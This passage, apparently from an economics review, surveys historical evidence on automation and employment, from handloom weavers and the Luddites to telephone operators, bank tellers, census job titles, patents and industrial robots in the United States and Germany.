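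Allen uses the costs of a model mill from John Lyons's doctoral thesis to calculate that a power loom broke even at 33 passes a minute when weavers' pay was at its height. If weavers had still earned 70 per cent of a labourer's wage, the loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute, a speed that looms reached only around 1820. He cites Ulster as support. Wages there were low, and manufacturers still wove linen by hand in the 1840s, although cotton power looms needed only minor changes to weave it. They adopted power looms in the 1850s, after the Famine had reduced the population and wages had begun to rise.

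Power looms also needed workers. If each weaver ran two looms, the 225,000 looms of 1845 needed about 112,000 weavers, and cotton weaving as a whole employed about 170,000 people, down from nearly 250,000 in 1820. On the same assumption, a rough estimate of the total for 1860 is 210,000, or fewer if weavers ran more than two looms each. Much of the job loss may therefore have been temporary. But the new jobs were in mills and went mostly to women at lower pay, so they did little for older men who wove at home.

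The Luddite protests of 1811 to 1816 came while the number of handloom weavers was still growing. They began in Nottinghamshire, where framework knitters broke the frames of employers who cut their rates or made shoddy goods. In Yorkshire the croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, attacked machines that did the same job. Lancashire crowds attacked power-loom mills at Middleton and Westhoughton in April 1812, when Britain had about 2,400 power looms and more than 200,000 handloom weavers. War had closed export markets and bread was expensive, so machines were only one of the crowds' grievances. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime that year, and in January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men. In 1826, after weavers' pay had collapsed, Lancashire crowds destroyed about a thousand power looms, but the number of power looms kept rising.

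### Engels' pause

The fate of the hand trades is part of a wider dispute about whether British workers gained anything from the first decades of industry. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen argued that they gained very little for a long time. He named the period after Friedrich Engels, who in 1844 described workers' poverty in the midst of industrial growth. According to Allen, output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by 12 per cent (quoted in Conversable Economist, *Is the US Economy Having an Engels' Pause*, 2019). The owners of capital took most of the gain and saved part of it, and their investment drove further growth. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market* (2021), Allen again describes average real wages as flat from 1770 to 1840, with rising inequality, and as growing from 1840 to the 1970s.

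Nicholas Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that output per worker grew faster than the purchasing power of wages, but finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true because workers do not buy the same things they make. If the price of bread rises faster than the price of cloth, a weaver's wage can keep pace with the value of the cloth and still buy less food. Measured against the prices of what workers produced, wages grew about as fast as productivity. This counts against displacement as the main cause of the pause, because in the task model, automation without enough new tasks lowers the labour share.

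Wage figures cover only people in work, so they miss much of what happened to families that lost their spinning income. Suppose a farm labourer earned 8 shillings a week and his wife earned 2 shillings from spinning. If his real wage rose by 12 per cent and her earnings disappeared, the family's income would fall from 10 shillings to about 9. For this reason, Schneider argues in *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* that unemployment should be part of the debate on living standards.

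### Telephone operators

The spread of the dial telephone in the United States allows a much clearer test. A town's telephone exchange switched from operators to machines within a few minutes, and the local newspaper usually reported the date. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used those dates to follow both the women who lost their jobs and the next generation of young women.

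Telephone operators connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In 1920 about 2 per cent of American working women had this job, as did about 4 per cent of young, white, American-born working women. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was then the largest employer in the United States. Up to 40 per cent of operators left each year, so perhaps one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 did the job at some point.

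Dials let callers make the connection themselves. AT&T began recommending them for large cities in 1917. Switching by hand became very expensive as the network grew, because each new subscriber added a possible connection to every other subscriber. By 1940 about 60 per cent of the company's telephones had dials, and the last exchange changed over in 1978.

AT&T had no complete list of these changes, known as cutovers, so Feigenbaum and Gross made one from a 1937 company document and more than 26,000 pages of old newspapers. They combined it with the full census returns from 1910 to 1940 for 2,922 cities, 332 of which had their first cutover by April 1940. Their main results cover only the roughly 2,850 cities of up to 100,000 people, where the whole town usually changed at once. Of these, 261 had a cutover.

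Larger cities tended to change over first, so the comparison allows for trends that differ with city size. Apart from city size, the timing could be close to arbitrary. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did so in March 1939. In the decades before a cutover, young women's employment, marriage and schooling followed similar paths in cities that were about to change and those that were not. After a cutover, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80 per cent and did not recover.

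#### The women who lost their jobs

To learn what happened to women already working as operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to find them in the next census. Researchers usually match people by name, age and birthplace, but this fails for most women of the period because they changed their surname when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross instead used family trees from FamilySearch, a genealogy website whose users attach census entries and marriage certificates to their ancestors. A descendant had often already linked a woman's 1920 census entry under her maiden name to her 1930 entry under her married name.

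Feigenbaum and Gross traced 27,473 telephone operators over ten years, 16,253 from 1920 and 11,220 from 1930. They compared these women with operators in cities that had no cutover, and with working women of similar age, family situation and background in the same neighbourhood. They traced fewer than one in five of the operators in the sample. Weighting corrected for differences between traced and untraced operators that the census recorded, such as age and birthplace, but could not correct for any others.

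Ten years on, existing operators in cities with a cutover were 8 percentage points less likely to still be telephone operators, a reduction of about a third. Few of them moved to other jobs in the telephone industry or to private switchboards in hotels and offices. Women who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all, while the effect on younger women's employment was smaller and less certain. Those who still had a job were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation, and their occupations typically paid about 5 per cent less. The census did not record wages until 1940, so Feigenbaum and Gross used each occupation's typical pay in that year, and their results do not capture pay cuts within an occupation.

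The Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor surveyed 78 displaced operators in two cities for a 1933 report. A year after losing their jobs, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked in other industries, leaving 27 in neither group. Many had been unemployed for a time, and many of those who found work earned less than before.

#### The women who came later

Young women who reached working age after a cutover did better. Among all white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the share working as operators fell by 0.66 percentage points, but the share in work rose by 0.03 points. The next table shows how each occupation's share changed among only the women in work.

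| Occupation | Change in share of working women aged 16 to 25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 |
| Sales clerks | +0.08 |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 |

Office jobs paid about as much as switchboard work, and restaurants paid less. The youngest women, aged 16 to 20, moved mainly into restaurants, and the typical pay of their occupations fell by about 2 per cent. The employment estimate has a margin of error of about 0.8 points in either direction, which is more than the whole loss of operator jobs. A full recovery fits the data best, but a partial one is possible.

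Feigenbaum and Gross tested several explanations for the recovery, including whether young women found work only by accepting lower pay. Wages in 1940 showed no clear fall in cities with a recent cutover, but the test covered 72 cities with cutovers and could not have detected a change of less than about 10 per cent. Young women also did not push others out, since their share of jobs in the growing occupations did not rise.

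The dial itself created little work for these women. Their employment in other telephone industry jobs did not grow, and most of the technicians who maintained the new equipment were men. Telephone companies often raised their rates after a cutover, and dialling saved a business less than an hour and a half a year per telephone. The dial was thus close to what Acemoglu and Restrepo call a so-so technology, one that raises productivity too little to replace the jobs it eliminates. Electricity and motor vehicles were spreading in the same years, but the number of electricians, mechanics and lorry drivers did not change when the dials arrived.

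The remaining explanation is that employers found new work for young women who would otherwise have worked the switchboards. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed typists or secretaries before, as when a doctor hired a stenographer to take notes on patients. In a working-paper version, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also found that newspaper advertisements for the growing occupations increased after cutovers. This is direct evidence of the reinstatement effect, which is hard to observe, but it covers only the office jobs. Restaurant work grew more, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no similar spread into new industries there.

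The recovery depended on the local economy. In cities with a lot of manufacturing, which mostly employed men, the loss of operator jobs tended to exceed the growth of new jobs. Cutovers also reduced employment among young women in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, with larger falls where the slump was worse. The women in the study also had advantages that Black women lacked, since AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940 and white women could choose from a wider range of other jobs.

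#### When machines arrive slowly

In English bootmaking, by contrast, mechanisation changed where people worked far more than how many were employed. Hillary Vipond (2024), in *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, used census records from 1851 to 1911 to follow the trade, which employed nearly a quarter of a million people, as it mechanised. About 152,000 craft jobs disappeared and about 144,000 new jobs appeared, a net loss of about 8,000. Craft jobs disappeared in every English county, while most of the new jobs were in Leicestershire and Northamptonshire.

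Vipond linked individuals from one census to the next and found that established bootmakers, particularly men, rarely lost their place, but young men increasingly stayed out of the trade. She attributes this to the pace of mechanization. When machines spread slowly, some demand for the old skill survives and incumbents can meet it, while newcomers have to look elsewhere. By contrast, a dial exchange replaced most of a town's telephone operators overnight, and older operators had the least time to adapt.

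### Bank tellers

The cash machine is the usual example of automation that did not reduce employment. Bessen described the case in his 2015 book *Learning by Doing*. By 2010 American banks had installed about 400,000 of the machines, which do much of what tellers used to do. The average number of tellers in an urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, and banks competing for customers opened more of them, so the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and accounts. The number of tellers in the United States rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

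In the terms of the task model, the productivity effect roughly made up for displacement among bank tellers. It seems to have fallen slightly short in the cities, since by Bessen's figures 43 per cent more branches with 35 per cent fewer tellers in each gives 7 per cent fewer tellers. Total employment in the United States grew by about 40 per cent from 1980 to 2010, so tellers became a smaller share of the workforce. Banks opened the new branches partly because of cash machines and partly, as the economist David Autor pointed out in 2015, because deregulation let them open more.

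After 2010 the number of tellers fell by more than a third, to about 350,000 by the early 2020s. Cash machines had taken over some of the work done in branches and made branches cheaper to run, whereas mobile banking removed much of the reason to visit one, because customers could deposit cheques by photographing them and send money from home. Banks closed branches and cut the teller jobs in them. Mergers and pressure to cut costs after the 2008 financial crisis also led to closures, and without a comparison group the national totals cannot show how much of the decline was due to mobile banking.

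Bessen's account also tracks the number of tellers, not what happened to individual tellers. An occupation can stay the same size and still lose many of its older members if the job changes and banks hire other people to do it. Feigenbaum and Gross contrast their results for incumbent workers with Bessen's findings and conclude that automation "is not entirely benign to the workers whose functions it performs".

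### The limits of case histories

Researchers choose which occupations to study with hindsight, and the choice affects their conclusions. Someone who studied bank tellers in 2010 would have concluded that cash machines did not harm employment, while someone who began in 2025 might have chosen tellers as an example of an occupation that technology destroyed. Telephone operators are a good case to study because one machine took over one task on a known date. Most automation is more gradual and affects only part of a job, so the findings on operators may not apply to it.

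Researchers also favor occupations with good records, so they tend to miss people whose work was informal. Schneider thinks economic historians overlooked the hand spinners partly because women combined several kinds of paid work and left fewer documents. As a result, the standard list of cases for a long time lacked what may be the largest one. Relying mainly on well-documented trades could understate the harm automation did, though relying on famous disasters would overstate it.

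Few trades are large enough to affect national employment. Spinning occupied 8 per cent of the British population, but switchboards employed only 2 per cent of working women in the United States at their peak. In a 2023 paper, Schneider and Vipond suggest that the First Industrial Revolution may be the only precedent for AI on the same scale. Adding up more cases would not give a national total, because the people who left a trade may have gone into hundreds of others, some of which did not exist when the machines arrived.

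## National accounts and census records: has new work kept pace?

National accounts cover every industry, so researchers don't have to choose which trades to study. But the accounts record pay and output, not tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer changes in tasks from the labour share, which in their model falls when machines take over people's work and rises when new tasks appear.

### Reading tasks from the labour share

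Acemoglu and Restrepo take the change in an industry's labour share and subtract the part that prices can explain. The labour share can drift when wages and machine costs grow at different speeds, even if people and machines go on doing the same tasks as before. They attribute the rest of the change to tasks:

change due to tasks = percentage change in labour share − (1 − σ) × (1 − labour share) × (growth in wages − growth in the cost of machines).

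Both growth rates allow for changes in productivity, and σ, the ease of replacing one task with another, is again 0.8.

Suppose the labour share in furniture-making falls from 60 to 57 per cent over five years, or by 5 per cent, while wages outpace machine costs by 2 per cent. With a σ of 0.8, the price term is 0.2 × 0.4 × 2, or 0.16 per cent. The change due to tasks is then −5.16 per cent, or about −1 per cent a year. With a σ of 1.2 it would be −4.84 per cent, so the choice of σ makes little difference.

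Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that the American labour share has fallen by about 6 percentage points, or a tenth, since the early 2000s, which is far more than prices could explain.

To separate displacement from reinstatement, Acemoglu and Restrepo look at each industry over five-year periods. They count a negative change as displacement and a positive one as reinstatement, then sum the results across industries, weighting each by its wage bill. If machines remove 9 per cent of an industry's labour demand and new tasks restore 4 per cent, the method records 5 per cent displacement and no reinstatement. It therefore understates both effects, but the difference between them is correct.

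### The balance since 1947

| Yearly change in US labour demand | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | −0.48% | −0.70% |
| Reinstatement | +0.47% | +0.35% |
| Balance | −0.01% | −0.35% |

In the forty years before 1987, new tasks for people appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones. After 1987, machines took over tasks nearly 50 per cent faster, while new tasks appeared 25 per cent more slowly. The net effect was to reduce labour demand by 0.35 per cent a year, which over thirty years left it about 10 per cent lower than if people had kept the same share of tasks. This estimate excludes the effect of higher productivity on labour demand, which Acemoglu and Restrepo count separately.

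The fall was steepest in manufacturing, where displacement cut labour demand by about 30 per cent between 1987 and 2017, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation* (2019). The national wage bill per person grew by 2.5 per cent a year in the earlier period and 1.33 per cent in the later one, with almost no growth after 2000. The change in the balance of tasks accounts for 0.34 points of that 1.17-point slowdown, and slower productivity growth accounts for most of the rest. So-so technologies, which displace workers but save little money, would produce both problems.

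These figures measure the demand for labour, not the number of jobs, which grew by tens of millions between 1987 and 2017. In *How Computer Automation Transformed the Work Landscape*, however, Restrepo (2025) notes that the share of men aged 25 to 54 who have a job or are looking for one has declined since the 1970s and 1980s, most sharply among men without a degree. He doubts that these men left the workforce because they had all they wanted, as Keynes might have hoped.

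### Farm machines and factory work

A study of American farming alone would have found only displacement between 1850 and 1910, because the new tasks were in industry. The table applies Acemoglu and Restrepo's labour shares for the two sectors to a simplified economy in which farming starts as a third of the total.

| Stage | Workers' share on farms | Workers' share in industry | Workers' share overall |
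|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 33% | 47% | 42.3% |
| Farms mechanise | 17% | 47% | 37.0% |
| New tasks appear in industry | 17% | 55% | 42.3% |
| Farming shrinks to a fifth of the economy | 17% | 55% | 47.4% |

Mechanisation lowers workers' overall share of income by more than 5 points, and the new industrial tasks restore it. The move of spending from farms to factories then adds another 5 points, although no tasks move between workers and machines. The real economy also had services, so the last column only illustrates the mechanism and is not an estimate of the American labour share.

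New work took decades to offset displacement, and people had to change occupations and often move. The offset also depended on a large sector where new tasks were multiplying. In the nineteenth century that sector was industry, but after 1987 displacement was strongest in manufacturing.

### Other reasons for a falling labour share

The decomposition counts any change in an industry's labour share that prices do not explain as a change in tasks. Several other things can also change the labour share, and the method does not directly measure machines taking over tasks.

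Market power is one of them. Suppose a firm has value added of 100 and pays 60 of it in wages. A rival closes, and the firm raises its prices until its value added is 110. Its workers do the same tasks for the same pay, so its labour share falls from 60 to about 54.5 per cent, and the method would record this as displacement of about 9 per cent.

Trade can also lower the labour share. If an American furniture maker imports parts that its own workers used to saw, and keeps only the automated finishing, its labour share falls because foreign workers, rather than machines, have taken over the sawing.

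The statistics can also be misleading. The US accounts treat spending on software and research as investment, which raises measured value added. As firms spend more on both, the measured labour share falls, whether or not the software replaces anyone. Self-employment also makes the labour share hard to measure, because statisticians have to guess how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is a return on the shop.

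Acemoglu and Restrepo checked their results against more direct signs of automation and found larger shifts of tasks away from workers in industries that installed more robots or had more routine jobs to begin with. Restrepo's review *Automation* (2023) reports that most studies of individual firms find a falling labour share at firms that automate, though Autor and colleagues note some prominent counterexamples. Restrepo adds that results for firms do not settle the national question, because automation can raise wages in general and move business between industries with different labour shares. The evidence supports the view that automation lowered labour shares where firms adopted it, but it does not establish that automation and too few new tasks caused all of the 0.35 per cent a year.

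### A record of new job titles

A more direct way to study reinstatement is to look for new work. Americans describe their jobs in their own words on census forms, and clerks at the Census Bureau sort the answers with an index of about 30,000 job titles. When clerks keep finding a title that isn't in the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares successive editions of the index from 1930 to 2018 to find the titles added in each decade, extending a method the economist Jeffrey Lin introduced in 2011.

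Job titles added to the census index include airplane designer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, artificial intelligence specialist in 2000 and wind turbine technician in 2010. Titles usually enter the index some time after the work begins. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and aeroplane inventors in the 1910 census, four decades before airplane designer was added.

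Public census files count the people in each of several hundred broad occupations, but not in each job title. Autor and colleagues therefore assumed that workers were spread evenly across the titles in an occupation. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles are new and it employs 100,000 people, they count 5,000 people in new work. By this method, about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles that were not in the 1940 index. The share was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent in production jobs.

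Assuming an even spread probably exaggerates the amount of new work, because new titles tend to have fewer holders than old ones. The 2026 paper replaced this assumption with the confidential job descriptions that individual workers wrote in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. It found that 18.3 per cent of workers in 2011–2023 held titles new since 1970, whereas the older method gives about one in three for the same titles. The older method's estimates were furthest above the direct count in sales, farming and mining, and transport, almost exact for technicians, and too low in health services.

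If the 60 per cent figure were too high by the same proportion, the true share would be about a third. It is probably higher, because titles from the 1940s and 1950s have had longer to gain workers, and because the 2026 count treated doubtful matches as old work. Both figures support the view that new kinds of work have employed a great many people. Neither includes titles that appeared after 2018, so both miss any jobs that recent AI systems have created.

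#### Has the flow slowed?

In 1950, 7.2 per cent of workers held job titles introduced in the previous two decades. At that rate, the share holding titles introduced over five decades would be 18 per cent, almost the same as the modern figure. Autor and colleagues warn against giving this match too much weight, because a title does not gain workers at a constant rate. Still, the comparison shows no sign of a collapse in new work.

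This can be consistent with the decomposition, where reinstatement weakened by a quarter after 1987, because the census record counts people with new job titles, while the national accounts measure workers' share of income. New work can keep employing people at the same pace but add less to the wage bill if more of it is badly paid.

The kind of new work has changed. Between 1940 and 1980, new job titles appeared across much the same range of occupations as existing jobs, including many factory and clerical jobs with mid-level pay. Since 1980, new work for graduates has been mainly in the professions, while new work for people without degrees has been mainly in low-paid personal and health services. In both 1950 and 2011–2023, workers under 30 and those with more education were more likely than others to hold new titles. A 55-year-old machinist who loses a job is therefore among the least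 likely to get a job with a new title, which fits the experience of the older telephone operators.

#### New names for old work

A new title may describe an old job. Autor and colleagues removed reworded entries, first with text-matching software and then by hand. They did not count "software applications developer", for example, because "software developer" was already in the index. However, they counted a new speciality as new work even when the activity was old. They included "sommelier", added in 2010, although restaurants had long employed people to choose wine, and "fingernail technician", added in 2000, which reflects a larger market for an old service.

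Pay is a partial test of whether new job titles describe new work. If the titles were only new names, the people who hold them should earn about the same as similar colleagues in the same occupation. In 2011–2023, workers with new titles earned about 1.8 per cent more than workers of the same age and education in the same occupation, industry and county. The premium was about 3.8 per cent for titles linked to new technology and 1.0 per cent for the others. Workers with titles from 2000 to 2018 earned almost 5 per cent more than those in jobs that existed in 1970, while titles from the 1970s carried no premium.

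This pattern could arise because new skills are scarce at first and then become common, or because employers give newer-sounding titles to people they already pay well. To address this, Autor and colleagues followed individuals from the 1940 census to the 1950 census and found that past experience of new work was associated with higher pay later. Even so, the small premium for titles without a link to technology is consistent with considerable renaming of existing jobs.

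The index can also miss new work when job titles stay the same, as when bookkeepers took on new tasks after switching from ledgers to spreadsheets. The Census Bureau made few updates in 1990 and 2010, so the number of titles added in a decade partly reflects the bureau's priorities. The bureau also seldom removes obsolete titles, so the index cannot show how much old work disappeared.

### Patents that replace and patents that complement

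To compare gains with losses, Autor and colleagues analyzed the text of every US utility patent from 1920 to 2018. Their software represented the meaning of words as numbers, so it could match a patent to an occupation even when the two texts used different words. They treated a patent as automation if it resembled a description of workers' tasks in a government dictionary of occupations, and as "augmentation", meaning a complement to people's work, if it resembled the job titles in the census index, which tend to describe what an occupation produces.

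A 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat, for example, counts as automation for laundry workers because the coat needs no pressing. A 1999 patent on strengthening fingernails counts as a complement to nail technicians' work. One patent can complement one occupation and automate another, so a system for storing confidential records may create work for computer scientists and remove it from billing clerks. Autor and colleagues kept only the closest 15 per cent of matches and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

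Occupations with 10 per cent more complementary patents gained new job titles about 1.8 per cent faster over a decade. Automation patents had no consistent effect on new titles.

Causation could run the other way if inventors target occupations that are already growing or whose labour has become expensive. Liu et al. (2025), who also compare patents with tasks, raise the same concern. Autor and colleagues therefore made a second set of estimates, using breakthrough patents from two decades earlier to predict which occupations would later attract each kind of invention. Those breakthroughs are unlikely to be responses to employment changes twenty years later. The table shows how 10 per cent more patents of each kind affect an occupation's employment over a decade.

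| Kind of patent and method | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary, simple comparison | +0.21% | +0.08% |
| Complementary, predicted from earlier breakthroughs | +0.52% | +0.28% |
| Automation, simple comparison | −0.03% | −0.20% |
| Automation, predicted from earlier breakthroughs | −0.28% | −0.51% |

By both methods, automation patents reduced employment more after 1980 than before, and complementary patents raised it less. The simple comparison supports this change fairly well, but the estimates from earlier breakthroughs are much less certain for 1940 to 1980. The estimate of −0.28 per cent for that period has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so it is compatible both with no effect and with the −0.51 per cent of the later period. Autor and colleagues say that their measures are too new to prove that automation has sped up. The patterns agree with Acemoglu and Restrepo's,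 which come from different data.

The patent results compare occupations within the same industry. Like comparisons between towns, they show which groups did better or worse than others, but they don't measure net job loss across the country.

Demand also affects new work, independently of invention. Among occupations with similar numbers of complementary patents, those more exposed to competition from Chinese imports after 1990 gained new titles more slowly. These occupations had not lagged between 1970 and 1990. Occupations serving an ageing population gained titles faster. Some of the weak reinstatement in the national accounts after 1987 may therefore be due to trade, which reduced existing jobs and the new work that would have grown out of them.

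### Counting studies

*Technology and jobs* (Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos, 2022) reviews research on technology and employment published between 1988 and April 2021. Its 127 studies, selected from 8,748 search results, all used data on at least one developed country since the 1980s. The technologies studied ranged from computers and robots to new products and general productivity growth.

Of the 103 studies that looked for machines or software replacing workers, 67 per cent found it. Of the 79 that looked for new jobs linked to the technology, 81 per cent found some. Among the studies with a result for net employment, 29 per cent found a gain and 18 per cent a loss. Another 35 per cent found that the effect depended on the workers or technology, and 18 per cent were inconclusive.

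Hötte and colleagues conclude that job creation has typically more than offset replacement, and that widespread fear of technological unemployment has so far lacked an empirical basis. They are more cautious about calling the net effect on employment positive, and they report that low-skilled, production and manufacturing workers have lost out.

Their counts give little information about the size of the effects. If three studies each found a 0.1 per cent gain in jobs and a fourth found a 5 per cent loss, the count would be three to one in favour of gains. The tests were also unequal. A study counted as evidence of job creation if demand rose for just one group of workers, even if it fell for everyone else. A finding of higher productivity counted as support for the idea that technology creates jobs by raising real incomes, whether or not any jobs followed. Many of the studies cover only certain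 firms or industries, so they could not have detected losses or gains elsewhere.

The result also varies with the technology. Among studies that tested whether technology replaced workers, 62 per cent of those on computers and communications found that it did, compared with 25 per cent of those on firms' innovations. In the innovation studies, the answer often depended on whether the firm had introduced a new product or a cheaper process. Studies that measured technology by productivity growth tended to find net job losses. Agreement was greatest on robots, with 13 of 15 studies finding that they replaced workers.

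## Industrial robots: comparisons of regions, industries and firms

Industrial robots are easier to study than most machines because the International Federation of Robotics, an industry group, surveys suppliers every year and reports how many robots each industry uses in about 50 countries. It counts only machines that work without an operator and that a factory can reprogram to weld, paint, assemble or pack, so looms, cranes and lifts do not qualify. The number of robots in the United States and western Europe rose fourfold between 1993 and 2007, and carmakers used 38 per cent of them. Because robots reached some industries long before others, economists can compare places and firms that got many of them with similar ones that got few.

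### Measuring a town's exposure

The federation does not record which towns the robots went to. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, estimated this for 722 commuting zones, the areas within which people travel to work, covering the whole mainland United States. They treated each industry's new robots as if they were spread evenly across its workers, so that

exposure = sum over industries of (the industry's share of local jobs × robots added per 1,000 workers in that industry).

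In a simplified example, carmakers add 40 robots per 1,000 workers, food factories add 5, and other industries add none. A town with 10 per cent of its jobs in car plants and 20 per cent in food factories has an exposure of 0.10 × 40 + 0.20 × 5, or 5 robots per 1,000 workers. A town with the same share of jobs in food factories but no car plant has an exposure of 1. In the real data, many parts of the country had an exposure of less than 1, while parts of the Midwest and Texas had between 5 and 10. Acemoglu and Restrepo also subtracted the robots that an industry would have added just by growing, which made little difference. They took the local job shares from the 1970 census, which predates the spread of robots.

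Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot figures from Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden to predict which American industries would automate, because American factories' own robot purchases can reflect other events that also affect jobs. If a union wins higher pay at a carmaker, the firm may buy robots and cut jobs, and some of those cuts would have happened without robots. A recession in Detroit would reduce both hiring and robot orders. A pay dispute in Michigan does not affect what an Italian factory buys, so when robot use rises in the same industry on both continents, the cause is more likely to be better robots. The five countries were ahead of the United States in adopting robots, partly because their populations were ageing faster and they had fewer middle-aged production workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it was so far ahead that its pattern might not apply to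 the United States.

The method fails if the same problem hit an industry in Europe and America at the same time and led factories in both places to automate. The data are also incomplete, because the federation could not assign about 30 per cent of robots to an industry and its industry figures for the United States begin only in 2004.

### Jobs and pay in American towns

Between 1993 and 2007 American employers added about one robot per 1,000 workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that adding that many robots in a commuting zone lowered the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points and hourly pay by 0.77 per cent, compared with a zone that added none. The standard error on the employment figure is 0.09 points, so an effect of zero is very unlikely. The estimate amounts to roughly six fewer jobs for each robot, since one robot per 1,000 workers is about 0.6 robots per 1,000 people,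 and a fall of 0.39 points is 3.9 jobs per 1,000 people.

A little over a third of the lost jobs were in manufacturing, and most of the rest were in construction, shops and personal services, whose customers had less to spend. Machinists, assemblers, welders and other manual workers bore most of the direct losses, and no occupation clearly gained. Even people with a master's degree or doctorate did no better in exposed zones than elsewhere. About three-quarters of the extra people without work had stopped looking for it, so the unemployment rate would have reflected only a small part of the job losses. More people also claimed retirement and disability benefits.

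Employment and pay followed similar paths in high-exposure and low-exposure zones from 1970 to 1990, before robots spread, which supports the comparison. When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended the period to 2014, the employment effect shrank to 0.25 points and the pay effect grew to 1.13 per cent. They suggest that some of the lost jobs may have come back as wages fell.

### Chinese imports and car towns

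American factories lost many jobs to Chinese competition in the same years, and researchers could mistakenly attribute those losses to robots. However, robots and Chinese imports mostly affected different industries. Carmakers and producers of plastics, chemicals and metal goods adopted the most robots, while textile and furniture makers adopted few. Within manufacturing, industries that added more robots tended to see smaller rises in Chinese imports, with a correlation of −0.39.

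Acemoglu and Restrepo also controlled for each zone's exposure to Chinese imports and its share of routine jobs. In the version that uses European robot figures directly, the employment effect of one more robot per 1,000 workers barely changed, from 0.43 to 0.45 points. They estimate that Chinese imports lowered the share of people in work by about 1 point, two and a half times the effect of robots.

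The car industry is a harder problem because its share of local jobs explains 67 per cent of the differences in exposure between zones, and seven of the ten most exposed zones are in Michigan. Anything else that hurt car towns after 1990 could therefore look like an effect of robots. To check, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the effects of car-industry robots and all other robots separately. They were 0.46 and 0.37 points, a difference small enough to be chance. Allowing for competing car exports from Germany, Japan and South Korea also changed the estimates little.

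Sequeira, Garrido and Santos (2020), in *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages*, reanalysed the American zones over the same years and found that robots begin to raise employment above a certain level of use. This turning point depends heavily on the few zones with very high exposure, most of which make cars. Acemoglu and Restrepo's results give it some support, because their estimate of the harm per robot rose from 0.45 to 0.57 points when they dropped the ten most exposed zones. That is consistent with each robot doing less harm where there are many of them, but it does not show that robots create jobs there.

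### From local losses to a national figure

Like any comparison of regions, the estimate of six jobs per robot leaves out gains that spread nationwide, such as savings from cheaper cars and profits for shareholders, who may live far from the factory.

To estimate the national effect, Acemoglu and Restrepo built a model in which commuting zones trade with one another and share profits. Based on outside evidence, they assumed that robots cut costs by about 30 per cent and that one robot does the work of three people in the tasks it takes over. In the model, one more robot per 1,000 workers lowers the national share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and pay by 0.42 per cent. That amounts to a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot, or about 400,000 jobs in all.

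Acemoglu and Restrepo advise more caution about their national estimate than about their local one. The national estimate changes little when they vary the assumptions within reasonable limits, but every version relies on the same model of how commuting zones affect each other. They also note that some responses, such as the creation of new tasks, may take time. If those tasks appeared in other regions or after 2007, neither estimate would count them.

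In MIT News' *How many jobs do robots really replace?*, Acemoglu said the results did not support the view that robots will take every job. There were still few robots in the period he studied. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) reports that American industry had 35 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 1993, 149 in 2014 and 255 in 2020. Applying the older per-robot estimates to the newer numbers would be risky, since the effect of each robot may change as robots become common.

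### Other countries

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. To isolate the effect of robots, they looked at the tasks people did in each industry before robots were common and estimated how many of them robots could do. Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour, enough to raise it by about 5 per cent over 14 years. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it did. In their 2015 working paper, they also found some evidence that middle-skilled people worked fewer hours.

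These results conflict less with the American ones than they seem to. A comparison of industries measures what happens to car workers when carmakers buy robots, but not the jobs lost in shops near the car plant. Such shops and other local services account for most of the American loss.

Germany offers the closest comparison with the United States because Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, used nearly the same method. They studied 402 German regions from 1994 to 2014, using social security records that follow individual workers. The average region's exposure rose by 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers, and the most exposed regions were home to Volkswagen, BMW and Audi. To isolate the effect of the technology, they used robot purchases in seven other European countries.

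They found no effect on total employment. Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer factory jobs and 2.0 more jobs outside manufacturing. The estimates control for Germany's investment in computers and its trade with China and eastern Europe. Trade matters because German factories gained a great deal from exports in those years, but controlling for it alone moved the estimated loss of factory employment only from 0.59 to 0.62 per cent.

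Both the factory losses and the gains elsewhere are significant by the usual statistical test. Dauth and colleagues also report a stricter test, which allows for the tendency of towns with similar industries to suffer the same shocks. By that test, neither figure is clearly different from zero once the analysis accounts for trade and computers. The direction of the results is consistent across many versions of the analysis, but the near balance of 1.7 against 2.0 is uncertain.

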